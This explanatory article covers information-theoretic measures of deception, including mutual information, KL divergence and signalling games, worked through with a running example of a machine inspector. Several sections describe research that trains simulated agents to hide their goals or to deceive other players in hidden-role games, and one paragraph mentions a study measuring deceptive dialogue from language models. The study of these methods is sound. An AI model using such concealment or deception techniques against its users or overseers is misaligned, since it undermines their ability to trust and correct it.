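# Information-theoretic measures of deception: what a message reveals, how far it moves beliefs, and how badly its sender is misread

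## Senders, receivers and the basic quantities

Information-theoretic measures of deception express, usually in bits, how well someone's behaviour hides a fact from an observer or how far it misleads the observer about that fact. They come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and philosophers, economists and cognitive scientists have since borrowed them. No single measure covers every kind of deception, because one that detects concealment may miss a bluff. A poker player, for example, can keep the same face whatever the cards, so that opponents learn nothing from it, or can bet confidently on a bad hand, so that opponents believe the hand is strong.

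Three questions recur in this work:

- How much does a message reveal about something its sender wants to hide?
- How far does the message move the receiver's beliefs?
- How badly does the receiver misread the sender's way of behaving?

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) combined three measures of deception, using a standard quantity for each. They used mutual information to measure what a message reveals. To measure how far the message moves the receiver's beliefs, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between those beliefs before and after the message. They used the same divergence between the sender's real behaviour and the behaviour the receiver expects to measure how badly the receiver misreads the sender.

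### The sender-receiver game

The usual setting is a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 and that Skyrms describes in *Signals* (2008). Chance picks a state of the world. A sender sees the state and sends a message. A receiver sees the message but not the state, and chooses an act. The payoffs depend on how the act fits the state. In Lewis's version, the two players have the same payoffs, and each state has exactly one right act.

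The messages start with no meaning. If sender and receiver both swap the roles of two messages, their payoffs stay the same, so any meaning a message acquires is conventional. Lewis called a pair of sender and receiver strategies a signalling system when the act always matches the state. With two states, two messages and two acts, there are two such systems, and nothing in the game favours either.

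Lewis assumed rational players who share common knowledge of the game. *Communication and Representation* (2020) recounts how Skyrms later replaced both assumptions with evolution or simple learning. In one of his learning models, the sender keeps an urn of coloured balls for each state and the receiver keeps one for each message. Each player draws a ball to decide what to do, and after a success adds another ball of the same colour to that urn. With two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, this process reaches a signalling system with probability one. The framework therefore applies to monkeys and bacteria as well as to people, and requires no account of what the players intend.

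A "message" here is anything the sender does that the receiver can observe and learn from. Alon and colleagues give the example of a co-worker who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine, and anyone watching learns something about the co-worker's taste.

A sender can *pool* states by sending the same message in each of them. If the sender pools all the states, the receiver can only choose the act that does best on average. That pair of policies can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. A sender can also pool some states and separate others, or choose randomly among several messages in one state. All these policies can be written as a table with a row for each state and a column for each message, where each entry is the probability of that message in that state. Martínez writes the sender's strategy this way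 in *Deception as Cooperation*. The *actual policy* is the table that describes what the sender really does.

The conventions grow because the sender and receiver have common interests. If the sender instead benefits from the receiver's mistakes, it has a reason to change its behaviour to destroy any correlation between state and message that helps the receiver. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on these games, concludes that when interests are completely opposed, no convention forms and no information passes. Deception requires interests that partly overlap, so that messages are reliable enough for the receiver to pay attention to them.

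### What the receiver has to assume

A receiver who reasons correctly updates by Bayes' rule. Write P(s) for the prior, the receiver's probability for state s before the message, and σ(m|s) for the probability that the sender sends message m in state s. The posterior, the probability after the message, is then

P(s|m) = P(s) σ(m|s) / Σ P(s′) σ(m|s′),

where the sum runs over all the states s′. Each state earns credit in proportion to how likely it was beforehand and how likely it made the message.

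Applying Bayes' rule requires the sender's policy σ. The receiver may see thousands of messages but never sees the policy that generates them, and so has to use an *assumed policy* instead. This may come from experience, the literal meaning of words, a theory of what the sender wants, or habit. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a belief rational when it follows from Bayes' rule with the sender's real strategy in the formula. A receiver who does the arithmetic correctly can still fail that test if the assumed policy is wrong.

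*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives the example of someone who says "dog" to a child while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. On hearing the word, a child who has kept count expects a dog with probability 0.8, while a child who assumes that the speaker only says "dog" for dogs is certain. Their beliefs differ only because they attribute different policies to the speaker.

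Communication engineers can usually ignore the possibility that a receiver decodes with the wrong key. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes a system in which the receiver is designed to reverse the transmitter's operation. It also sets aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A theory of deception has to allow for a wrong key. Researchers disagree about whether all deception involves one, and this dispute accounts for a good part of the disagreement between the measures.

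The running example is a machine that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. An inspector examines it and reports "pass" or "fail" to a buyer who cannot examine it. The buyer believes the inspector is careful but fallible, when in fact the inspector is lenient with faulty machines.

| Chance of a "pass" | Sound machine | Faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed policy | 90% | 10% |
| Actual policy | 90% | 70% |

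When the report is "pass", the buyer calculates the probability that the machine is sound as 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Under the actual policy, the probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.5625, so the buyer is nearly convinced by a report that justifies only a slight lean towards "sound".

The buyer also misreads a "fail", though by less. A failed machine has a 0.1 chance of being sound under the assumed policy and a 0.25 chance under the actual one, since the lenient inspector fails only 30% of the faulty machines. The pass rate could give the buyer a clue without opening a machine, because the assumed policy implies that half of all reports will be passes and the real inspector passes 80%.

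### Lying and deceiving

Lying depends on what a sender states, while deceiving depends on what happens to the receiver's beliefs. Sobel counts a message as a lie when its accepted meaning excludes the true state, regardless of what the audience concludes from it. If everyone understands "pass" to mean "this machine is sound", the inspector lies in passing a faulty one. A buyer who knew the inspector was lenient would discount the report and would not be deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats "deceive", but not "lie", as a success verb. People can also deceive without lying, by wearing a wedding ring when unmarried or by saying something true. For example, a woman asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week might truthfully reply that he has been ill for a fortnight, without mentioning that she had a date with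 him last night.

The three measures of deception do not require the message to have an accepted meaning, and none includes a term for the sender's intention, although many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. Low mutual information therefore shows only that a message reveals little. High divergence shows only that the receiver's beliefs have moved far or, in its other use, that the receiver is wrong about the sender's policy. Calling the sender deceptive requires a further argument, often about what the sender stands to gain.

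### Entropy, mutual information, divergence and score

All the quantities below use logarithms to base 2, so the unit is the bit, a word that Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. A switch with two positions stores one bit. Ten such switches have 2¹⁰ joint positions and store ten bits. Much of the logarithm's appeal is that it lets us add amounts of information instead of multiplying numbers of possibilities.

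**Entropy** measures uncertainty about the state before any message arrives:

H(S) = Σ P(s) log₂ (1/P(s)).

For the machine with even odds, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If three machines in four were sound, H would be 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. Entropy is zero when one state is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. A useful way to picture it is as a number of yes-or-no questions. If a machine has one of four faults, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a mechanic who asks about the likeliest fault first needs 1.75 questions on average, and the entropy is also 1.75 bits. (The match is exact here because the probabilities are powers of one half. In general the best average lies somewhere between the entropy and one question more.)

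**Mutual information** is the amount by which a message reduces that uncertainty, on average:

I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M),

where H(S|M) is the entropy that remains once the message is known, averaged over the messages. Suppose a warning lamp on the machine agrees with its true condition three times in four, whichever condition that is. After either colour the odds are three to one, so I = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. A lamp that is right 75% of the time thus supplies less than a fifth of what there is to know, which is lower than most people would guess. The quantity is symmetric: H(M) − H(M|S) gives the same result, as Trîmbiţaş (2012), in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, notes.

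Mutual information is calculated from only the prior and the sender's actual policy, so it does not depend on the receiver. It also does not depend on what the messages are supposed to mean. A lamp that is always wrong carries a full bit, the same as a lamp that is always right, because anyone who knows the signal is inverted can recover the state. Skyrms notices something similar in Lewis's game. If the receiver reliably performs the wrong act for each state, the messages carry as much information as possible, yet it seems natural to say that they have communicated nothing, or that they have communicated misinformation.

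**Kullback-Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions p and q over the same possibilities:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is the average of log₂(p/q), taken under p. The textbook notes *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information* explain it as the inefficiency of assuming q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose p gives "sound" and "faulty" a probability of 1/2 each, while q gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Then D(p‖q) = 0.5 × log₂(2/3) + 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.208 bits.

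The divergence depends on the order of the distributions. Reversing the same two gives D(q‖p) = 0.189 bits, which is a small difference, but the difference can be arbitrarily large. If someone tosses a two-headed coin believing it is fair, the divergence is 1 bit per toss. Each head adds a little evidence against the belief, though no run of heads can disprove it. If they instead toss a fair coin believing it is two-headed, the divergence is infinite, because the belief gives tails zero probability. In general, D(p‖q) is infinite whenever an outcome is possible under p but has zero probability under q.

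The study of deception uses KL divergence in two ways. D(posterior‖prior) measures how far a receiver's beliefs move. With finitely many states it is always finite, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. D(actual policy‖assumed policy), averaged over the states, measures how badly a sender is misread. It can be infinite, because the sender may send a message that the assumed policy rules out. For example, if a buyer is sure that no faulty machine ever passes inspection, but the inspector passes one faulty machine in a thousand, the divergence is infinite even though the harm to the buyer may be slight.

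Mutual information is also a KL divergence. The course notes *Mutual Information* define it as the average divergence from one variable's overall distribution to its distribution given the other. Either colour of the lamp shifts the odds from even to three to one, a divergence of 0.189 bits. Because this is the same for both colours, it is also the average, and therefore the lamp's mutual information.

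The **logarithmic score** applies to one belief on one occasion. It is the logarithm of the probability that the belief gave to the state that turned out to be true:

score = log₂ q(true state).

The best possible score is 0, which a receiver gets by being certain of the truth, and the score falls without limit as the probability given to the truth approaches zero. A buyer who gives "sound" a probability of 3/4 scores log₂ 0.75 = −0.415 if the machine is sound and log₂ 0.25 = −2 if it is faulty. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* uses this score to judge whether a signal has made a receiver's beliefs less accurate.

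KL divergence is the average loss in logarithmic score from holding the belief q when p is correct. If half of all machines are sound, the buyer who always says 3/4 averages (−0.415 − 2)/2 = −1.208, while a buyer who says 1/2 averages −1. The difference of 0.208 bits is the D(p‖q) computed above. Because KL divergence is never negative, no one can improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities.

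## Measuring how much a message reveals

A sender with something to hide can try to behave the same way whatever the truth is. The mutual information between the state and the sender's messages measures how closely the sender achieves this. It is zero if the messages have the same probabilities in every state, and it equals the full entropy of the state if no two states share a message. On the view that deception is concealment, a sender deceives to the extent that its policy keeps the mutual information low.

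For the lenient inspector, passes make up 80% of reports, so the reports have an entropy of 0.722 bits. Much of that is noise unrelated to the machine's condition. Once the condition is known, the report still has an entropy of 0.469 bits if the machine is sound and 0.881 bits if it is faulty, or 0.675 bits on average. The mutual information between the report and the condition is the difference, 0.722 − 0.675 = 0.047 bits. Under the policy the buyer assumes, it would be 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The buyer therefore thinks a report removes about half of the uncertainty about a machine, when it removes less than a twentieth.

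### The case for mutual information

The calculation needs only the prior and the actual policy. An auditor could estimate both from a long record of machines and reports, without asking any buyer what they believed. This helps when nobody can find out the receiver's beliefs, or when the sender is hiding something from everyone and there is no particular receiver to ask.

Mutual information also covers both of the poker player's methods. A blank face carries zero bits about the cards, and bluffing reduces how much the player's bets reveal. Suppose that half of all hands are strong and that the player always bets on those. If the player never bets on a weak hand, an opponent can tell whether the hand is strong by whether the player bets, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the player also bets on a third of the weak hands, it falls to 0.459 bits. If the player bets on all of them, it falls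 to zero, the same as for a blank face.

The best argument for mutual information as a measure is that it sets an upper limit on what any receiver can learn from the message. By the data-processing inequality, a receiver who has only the message cannot increase the information it carries about the state by decoding it, summarising it or running it through a computer. A buyer who knows exactly how lenient the inspector is can improve their average logarithmic score by up to 0.047 bits over someone who ignores the reports. If the buyer only has to guess "sound" or "faulty", the best strategy is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If a sender reduces the mutual information to zero, observers who see only the messages can learn nothing about the state.

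### The reversed inspector

The limit holds for the best possible receiver, and real receivers may do much worse. Suppose an inspector examines machines carefully but then reverses the reports, so that 10% of sound machines pass and 90% of faulty ones do. These reports carry 0.531 bits, as many as those of the careful inspector the buyer has in mind, but a buyer who trusts them is wrong nine times out of ten.

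| Inspector | Mutual information | Correct guesses by a buyer who knows the policy | Correct guesses by a buyer who trusts the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.531 bits | 90% | 90% |
| Lenient | 0.047 bits | 60% | 60% |
| Passes everything | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | 0.531 bits | 90% | 10% |

The reversed inspector hides no more information than the careful one, but most people would call the reversed inspector the worst deceiver in the table. Mutual information misses this difference because, as with the lamp that is always wrong, it ignores what the receiver takes a message to mean.

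Custy and Rowe faced the same problem in *Conditional Entropy for Deception Analysis*, which studies military deception and computer security. They measured the conditional entropy H(S|M), the uncertainty left after the message. For a fixed prior, it falls by the same amount that mutual information rises.

Custy and Rowe treat a deceiver as noise in a communication channel. In a *one-sided* deception, the deceiver has a reason to disguise only one of two states. For example, a vendor passes off poor goods as good ones but has no reason to disguise the good ones. A *two-sided* deception disguises each state as the other. In their example, from Cairo in 1942, the British planner Oliver Thynne discovered that the Germans could recognise dummy aircraft by the struts under their wings. His superior, Dudley Clarke, told him to put struts under the wings of all the real aircraft, so that they would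 look like dummies.

In a one-sided deception, the target's uncertainty rises steadily with the deceiver's success rate. In a two-sided deception with equal success rates on both sides, uncertainty rises until the evidence is false half the time, then falls. If nearly all the dummies look real and nearly all the real aircraft look like dummies, an attacker who notices this can bomb whatever looks fake. Custy and Rowe conclude that a two-sided deceiver who wants to eliminate this risk should aim for a success rate of about one half on each side. A higher rate would fool more targets but also create a pattern that a target could exploit.

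They apply this to honeypots, which are computers that administrators set up as bait for intruders. An administrator can also make an ordinary computer look like a honeypot to scare intruders away. Mixing the two disguises may make an intruder's observations worthless. If both disguises work too well, though, the intruder can learn to assume that each computer is the opposite of what it looks like. To prevent this, they suggest making every computer on the network look like a honeypot, which is called pooling in this report.

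Their analysis also shows why anonymity helps a deceiver. Unreliable reports do more damage when a buyer cannot tell them from reliable ones. Suppose that one inspector is perfectly honest, another passes everything, and each handles half of the machines. A buyer who knows which inspector wrote each report has 0.5 bits of uncertainty left on average, since the honest inspector's reports leave none and the other's leave one bit. A buyer who cannot tell the inspectors apart has 0.689 bits left.

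This measure is in some tension with Custy and Rowe's own definition of deception as presenting a specific false version of reality, which they distinguish from merely denying information to an adversary. They quote the military historian Barton Whaley, for whom a successful deception leaves the adversary "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Conditional entropy is highest when even a well-informed target would be uncertain, which is closer to denying information. Perhaps for this reason, they use it together with the deceiver's probability of success. The reversed inspector succeeds 90% of the time, but a well-informed target would have only 0.469 bits of uncertainty left.

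### Training agents to hide a goal

Because mutual information requires no model of the receiver, a designer can build it into a sender's training before any receiver exists. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, did this with simulated agents. One agent, Alice, knows which of two goals carries a reward. A second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, and her objective is

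E[r] + β I(A;G|X),

where r is her reward, A her action, G the goal and X her position. The number β sets how much information matters compared with reward. A positive β pays Alice for making her goal obvious, and a negative β fines her for it.

The information term, written as an average KL divergence, compares Alice's action probabilities in a given position when she has a particular goal with her probabilities there averaged over both goals, which the researchers call her "habit". During training, her reward at every step includes β times this divergence. Alice therefore learns to avoid actions that reveal her goal now and positions where she would have to reveal it later. A second version of the objective uses the information between goal and position. It suits observers who can see where an agent is but not what it does, such as someone who watches a robot arm but cannot measure the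 forces in its joints.

The first task takes place on a five-by-five grid with goals in the two top corners. Alice earns 1 point for reaching the correct corner and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one. With β = 0.025, she heads left or right immediately, and her first step usually reveals the goal. With β = −0.025, she walks straight up for as long as she can before turning. Both routes are the same length, so she loses nothing by turning late.

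Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to race her. They trained five Alices of each kind and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported results for the best Bob. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learnt to hide it than when she had learnt to share it, so Alice won more of the races. Results for an Alice with β = 0 were in between, but closer to those for the sharing Alice.

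In the second task, the goals are doors, and each agent can pick up only one key. Alice can take the key to the right door, which reveals her goal, or hide her goal by walking further to a master key that opens both. Bob starts closer to the doors and wins if he learns the goal early. Alice trained alone and faced Bob only afterwards. With β at zero or 0.25, she always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With β = −0.25, she learnt to take the longer route by the master key in about half of cases, even though this lost her some reward in training, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half of the time.

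The environments are small and simple, but the results support the claim that lowering mutual information hurts an observer nobody has modelled. They do not show that Bob was misled. He trained against the same frozen Alice that he later raced, so he had every chance to learn her actual policy, and he lost time because the evidence came late. Every successful walk ends on Alice's goal, so her whole route reveals one bit whether she hides or shares. The training only changes how early an observer receives it.

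Strouse and colleagues also note that an observer with limited computing power may fail to decode everything Alice gives away, so the information is an upper bound on what Bob can infer. This makes it a cautious measure for someone who wants to hide, but it can overstate how much gets across for someone who wants to be understood, since a partner may be unable to read even a perfectly informative signal. Alon and colleagues instead leave information out of the agents' objectives and use it only to measure the concealment that arises when the agents pursue ordinary rewards.

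### Putting a price on privacy

A sender can also want to reveal one thing and hide another. A driver who reports travel times to a traffic service helps everyone estimate congestion, but the reports also show where the driver has been. Farokhi and Nair (2015), in *Mutual Information as Privacy-Loss Measure in Strategic Communication*, model this as a game. The receiver wants to estimate a quantity X. The sender has a measurement of X and a private fact W that is correlated with X or with the measurement, and sends a message Y. If X̂ is the receiver's estimate and d(X, X̂) is the cost of its error, the sender minimises

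E[d(X, X̂)] + ϱ I(Y;W).

The receiver minimises only the first term. The "privacy ratio" ϱ is the price the sender puts on each unit of leaked information.

Like most signalling games, this one has a useless equilibrium, in which the message is random and the receiver ignores it. Farokhi and Nair prove that there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver takes every message literally, provided that the messages are possible values of X. The sender chooses the policy that would be best for it if the receiver believed every message. The receiver then cannot reduce the error by reinterpreting the messages. If it could, the sender could have sent the reinterpreted messages in the first place. They would leak no more about W, by the data-processing inequality, and would produce a smaller error, so the original policy would not have been the best.

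In the numerical example, X and W each have five equally likely values and agree 70% of the time. The sender knows X exactly, so an honest report leaks 0.865 of the 2.32 bits in W. As ϱ rises, the sender tells the truth until ϱ reaches 0.38, then starts to mix in false reports.

A short calculation explains the threshold. Honest reports leak most when X and W agree. When W is 3, an honest sender reports 3 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.05, so 3 is fourteen times as likely. If the sender replaces a few of these 3s with 1s, each replacement adds one error and reduces the leak by ln 14 = 2.64 nats. The lie is worthwhile once ϱ exceeds 1/2.64, or 0.38 (0.26 if leaks are measured in bits). Below that threshold, even the most protective lie loses more in accuracy than it gains in privacy.

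This case makes it hard to treat low mutual information as a sign of deceit. The sender deliberately makes false statements, which reduce what the receiver can learn about W. But the receiver's errors also harm the sender, who would rather the estimate were right. Farokhi and Nair say that the driver aims to protect her privacy, not to deceive the system.

In their extension to several senders, the receiver can combine everyone's messages to estimate X. If X is correlated with a sender's private fact, the receiver can then use that estimate to infer the fact. A sender who counts only what their own messages reveal will underestimate what the receiver knows.

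### Hiding information and corrupting it

Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, separate hiding from the production of false beliefs. They build on a scheme that Borden and Kopp devised independently in 1999, one while working on electronic warfare and the other while trying to explain deception in society and computing. It starts from Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel,

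C = W log₂(1 + S/N),

where W is now the bandwidth, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. The scheme has four classes:

- **Degradation** buries the signal in noise. The deceiver can raise N, for example by flooding someone with irrelevant documents, or lower S, as camouflage does. Either way the capacity falls towards zero.
- **Denial** takes away the means of observing, so that W falls to zero. A card player who sits in front of a bright window so that opponents cannot see his face is an example.
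- **Corruption** replaces a real message with a false one so similar that the victim cannot tell the difference.
- **Subversion** changes how the victim processes messages. Political "spin" does this when it persuades people to interpret a fact in a way that suits the speaker.

Denial and the noisy form of degradation make the victim uncertain, and the victim usually knows that something is wrong. Camouflage, corruption and subversion can leave the victim with a false belief and no suspicion. Mutual information does not distinguish between these two groups. Corruption by mimicry lowers it just as noise does, because a false message that looks exactly like a real one makes the real one less informative. The lenient inspector's passes for faulty machines are a case of corruption, and they reduce the mutual information to 0.047 bits, a value that an honest inspector with a very poor instrument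 could also produce.

To see how these deceptions affect cooperation, Kopp and colleagues simulated a population of 50 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. An agent scores 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent remembers its last three opponents' moves but not who made them. A degrading agent replaces its opponent's memories with random moves, and a corrupting agent changes every remembered defection into cooperation. The deceiver loses a fixed amount from its score each time, whether or not the deception helps. In every generation the two lowest scorers die and two offspring replace them, with parents chosen partly by score. Each run lasted 5,001 steps, and they averaged 30 runs for each setting.

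Degradation was sustainable only up to a cost of about 0.2. Even then deceivers remained rare, because agents who always defected without deceiving benefited from the confusion without bearing the cost. But a few deceivers were enough to drive out many cooperators. Corruption kept its effect up to a cost of about 0.9 and produced more exploitative agents over a wider range of costs. It also rose and fell in waves that closely fitted an epidemic model. When deception had no cost, cooperation collapsed completely, after just over 2,600 generations with degradation and just over 500 with corruption.

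In this model, planting a false belief does more damage than causing confusion, which supports treating the two separately. Kopp and colleagues also compare the results to the spread of "fake news", but the results support that comparison less well. The simulation writes each deception directly into the victim's memory, so victims have no message to doubt, and they cannot recognise an agent that has deceived them before. The cost of a deception is also the same however effective it is. The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9 are specific to these payoffs and rules, and the simulation never calculates mutual information or channel capacity for its agents.

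### Whether withholding is deceiving

Many philosophers would object to the whole approach, arguing that keeping someone ignorant is not deceiving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A blank poker face causes no false belief, and neither does a locked filing cabinet, even though the cabinet leaves zero mutual information between its contents and anything a visitor can see.

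The distinction between concealment and deception also matters morally. Mahon observes in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think it is generally permissible to keep secrets and generally wrong to lie. Someone who keeps a password secret, for example, conceals information without deceiving anyone.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, side with the traditional view on this point, though they drop the requirement of intention to include animals. They hold that a deceptive signal must leave the receiver's probabilities less accurate than before. Someone who merely stops another person from learning more may be sneaky, but is not deceiving them, only "keeping someone in the dark", in the philosopher Thomas Carson's phrase. Fallis and Lewis apply this even to a firefly that imitates another species' mating signal and eats the males it attracts. They argue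 that the signal no longer misleads the males once their expectations match how often it comes from a predator.

Fallis and Lewis name several authors on the other side, who hold that preventing someone from ending up better informed is enough for deception. They include Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, the animal researcher Marc Hauser, and Fallis himself in an earlier paper. The psychologist Paul Ekman takes a similar position on lying. In the Paul Ekman Group's *Season 2, Episode 18 "Headlock"*, a commentary on a television drama, he counts concealment as lying unless the parties have agreed beforehand to keep the matter private, because it misleads the target without permission or warning. This condition would excuse the poker player, whose opponents all accept that the cards are secret, but not the inspector.

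Both sides can accept that withholding sometimes deceives in the traditional sense. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, argues that half-truths and omissions can be as misleading as outright lies, and Dynel (2020), in *To Say the Least*, sets out conditions under which withholding information is deceptive. Silence can be a message too. Suppose a seller never mentions faults, but a buyer assumes that sellers disclose nine faults out of ten. If the buyer starts out 50% sure that a machine is sound, the seller's silence raises that to 91%. A buyer who knows that this seller never mentions faults stays at 50%. The silence carries zero bits in both cases, but only the first buyer forms an unwarranted belief.

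Mutual information also fails to measure the broader notion of keeping people ignorant. *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark* (Fallis 2020) defines this as intentionally causing someone not to have a true belief, by whatever means, and extends the definition to degrees of belief. Deceiving someone is one way to do this. *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* gives the example of James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, who kept the public ignorant of government surveillance by denying to Congress that it was collecting data on millions of Americans. The reversed inspector also keeps trusting buyers from the truth, even though the reports carry 0.531 bits. A receiver with no other evidence stays largely in the dark when mutual information is low, but a receiver who is wrong about the sender's policy can stay in the dark even when it is high.

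## Measuring how far a signal moves the receiver's beliefs

Belief movement, D(posterior‖prior), depends only on the receiver's own beliefs. A "pass" takes the buyer who trusts the inspector from even odds to a probability of 0.9 for "sound", so the movement is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits.

Alon and colleagues use this quantity to measure how much credence a receiver gives a signal, and they interpret a low value as scepticism. The inspector example fits that interpretation. A buyer who knows how lenient the inspector is moves only from 0.5 to 0.5625 after the same "pass", a change of 0.011 bits, and a buyer who thinks the inspector passes everything keeps the same belief as before.

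The measure can be calculated for a single message without knowing the sender's actual policy. It also detects messages that only confirm what the receiver already believed. Alon and colleagues gave their simulated receivers flat priors, but they conclude in a note that the measure would still work if a message agreed with a prior that already leaned one way. The receiver's best guess would stay the save, but the spread around it would narrow, so the divergence would be above zero. If the receiver knows that the message is uninformative, both the guess and the spread stay the same, and the divergence is zero.

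The receiver's beliefs are hard to observe. An experimenter can ask the receiver for probabilities before and after a message, but often has to model the receiver instead. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a "naïve" listener, who assumes that the speaker is truthful with probability 1 − ε about any feature they mention. If ε is 0.1 and the listener starts at even odds on a yes-or-no feature, a claim about that feature moves their belief by 0.531 bits, whoever makes it. Low movement therefore can't reveal scepticism in this listener, because the model assumes they trust every speaker equally.

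### Skyrms's vector

Skyrms uses the same formula for the amount of information in a signal. He thinks the content of a signal needs more than one number, since a "pass" and a "fail" can move probabilities equally far in opposite directions. As Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains, Skyrms represents the content as a list with one entry for each state, the entry being log₂ of the state's new probability over its old one. With the trusting buyer's numbers, the content of a "pass" is

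⟨log₂(0.9/0.5), log₂(0.1/0.5)⟩ = ⟨0.848, −2.322⟩,

with "sound" first, and the content of a "fail" is the same pair in reverse order. The 0.531 bits are the average of the two entries, weighted by the new probabilities. A state that the signal rules out gets −∞. For example, if there are four equally likely states and the sender uses a signal only in the second, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, give its vector as ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩. Skyrms regards an ordinary proposition, such as "the second state holds", as the special case where some entries are −∞.

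Skyrms, however, usually calculates his probabilities from the real frequencies of the states and the sender's actual policy, not from the receiver's beliefs, so he can apply the measure to bacteria. On his definition, the lenient inspector's "pass" carries 0.011 bits, even though it moves the trusting buyer's beliefs by 0.531 bits. Averaged over all messages, Skyrms's quantity is the mutual information. A signal can also carry information without reaching anyone. In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville imagine an organism that sends two perfectly correlated internal signals, one of which goes nowhere. Skyrms's measure gives both signals the same amount of information, but only one can influence what the organism does.

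Even someone who applies the formula to the receiver's beliefs must weight each message by how often the sender actually sends it, rather than how often the receiver expects it, when calculating the average movement. Suppose a buyer wrongly takes a careful inspector for a lenient one. The buyer expects 80% of reports to be passes, which would barely move their beliefs, and so expects an average movement of 0.047 bits. In fact, half of the reports are fails, each of which moves the buyer's beliefs by 0.189 bits, and the average is 0.100 bits. Freeborn (2025) uses the sender's actual frequencies in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*.

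Godfrey-Smith objects to defining content as changes in probability. He argues that a receiver who has to act needs to know how the world probably is, and gains nothing from also learning how the probabilities have changed. He suggests listing the new probabilities instead, so that the content of the "pass" would be ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩. A signal can then have a definite content while carrying no information, which is awkward. He thinks this is tolerable, because people still learn something from a forecast of a 50% chance of rain in a place where that is the usual chance, provided the forecaster might have given a different figure. Shea and colleagues adopt his list, but stipulate that a signal has no informational content if it leaves every probability unchanged.

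A more serious problem for a theory of deception is that Skyrms's definition of content makes it difficult for a signal's content to be false. Birch argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that Skyrms's account does not escape this old difficulty for information-theoretic theories of meaning. In the inspector example, a "pass" rules out "faulty", in Skyrms's sense, only if no faulty machine ever passes. If the inspector passes one, the −∞ becomes a finite number, so the content of the "pass" becomes weaker but not false. Using the receiver's own beliefs avoids this, since a buyer can be certain that passed machines are sound and be wrong.

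### Influence without direction

A "pass" moves the trusting buyer's beliefs by 0.531 bits whether it comes from the careful, the lenient, or the reversed inspector, because the buyer interprets all three with the same assumed policy. Belief movement measures influence, so it doesn't distinguish the careful inspector, who informed the buyer, from the reversed one, who misled them. A sound proof may well move a reader's beliefs further than most lies would.

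The entries of the vector do have signs, so one remedy is to use only the entry for the true state. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained simulated agents this way. In their game, a blue team tries to drag a general to the edge of the map, a red player tries to find and shoot the general, and a green player harvests wood. Players don't announce their roles, so others have to infer them from their actions. The researchers define ρ as the factor by which an action would multiply another player's probability for the agent's true role, and add a bonus proportional to −log ρ to the agent's reward. In the machine example, an inspector with this bonus would gain 2.322 for passing a faulty machine and lose 0.848 for passing a sound one.

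They trained two groups of four agents and gave the bonus to the red players in one group. The bonus was deliberately small, about a quarter of the reward in early tests, so that the agents would still play to win. They report that it made agents effective at deceiving the others and improved the agents' own performance in the game. A red agent cannot see anyone's beliefs, so it has to predict what each of the others would infer, which depends on what it thinks they have seen. For example, shooting at the general gives the agent away only if the onlooker knows that the general is there.

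### Lies that move nothing

Belief movement can also be low when deception has clearly succeeded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common objection to the traditional definition of deceiving is that people can deceive someone by causing them to *keep* a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan test for this by asking whether the victim would have given up the belief "but for the act" of the deceiver.

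Suppose a buyer is 90% sure that a faulty machine is sound, then hears a grinding noise that is nine times as likely to come from a faulty machine. The buyer's confidence drops to 50%, but returns to 90% when the inspector says "pass". The movement is 0.531 bits if measured from just before the "pass", but zero if measured from before the noise. Chisholm and Feehan's test suggests using as the prior the belief that the buyer would have held without the message. Here that is 50%, because the noise came first. The test is much harder to apply if the inspector speaks early enough to stop the buyer from calling a mechanic, because the buyer then stays at 90% throughout and never forms the belief needed for the comparison.

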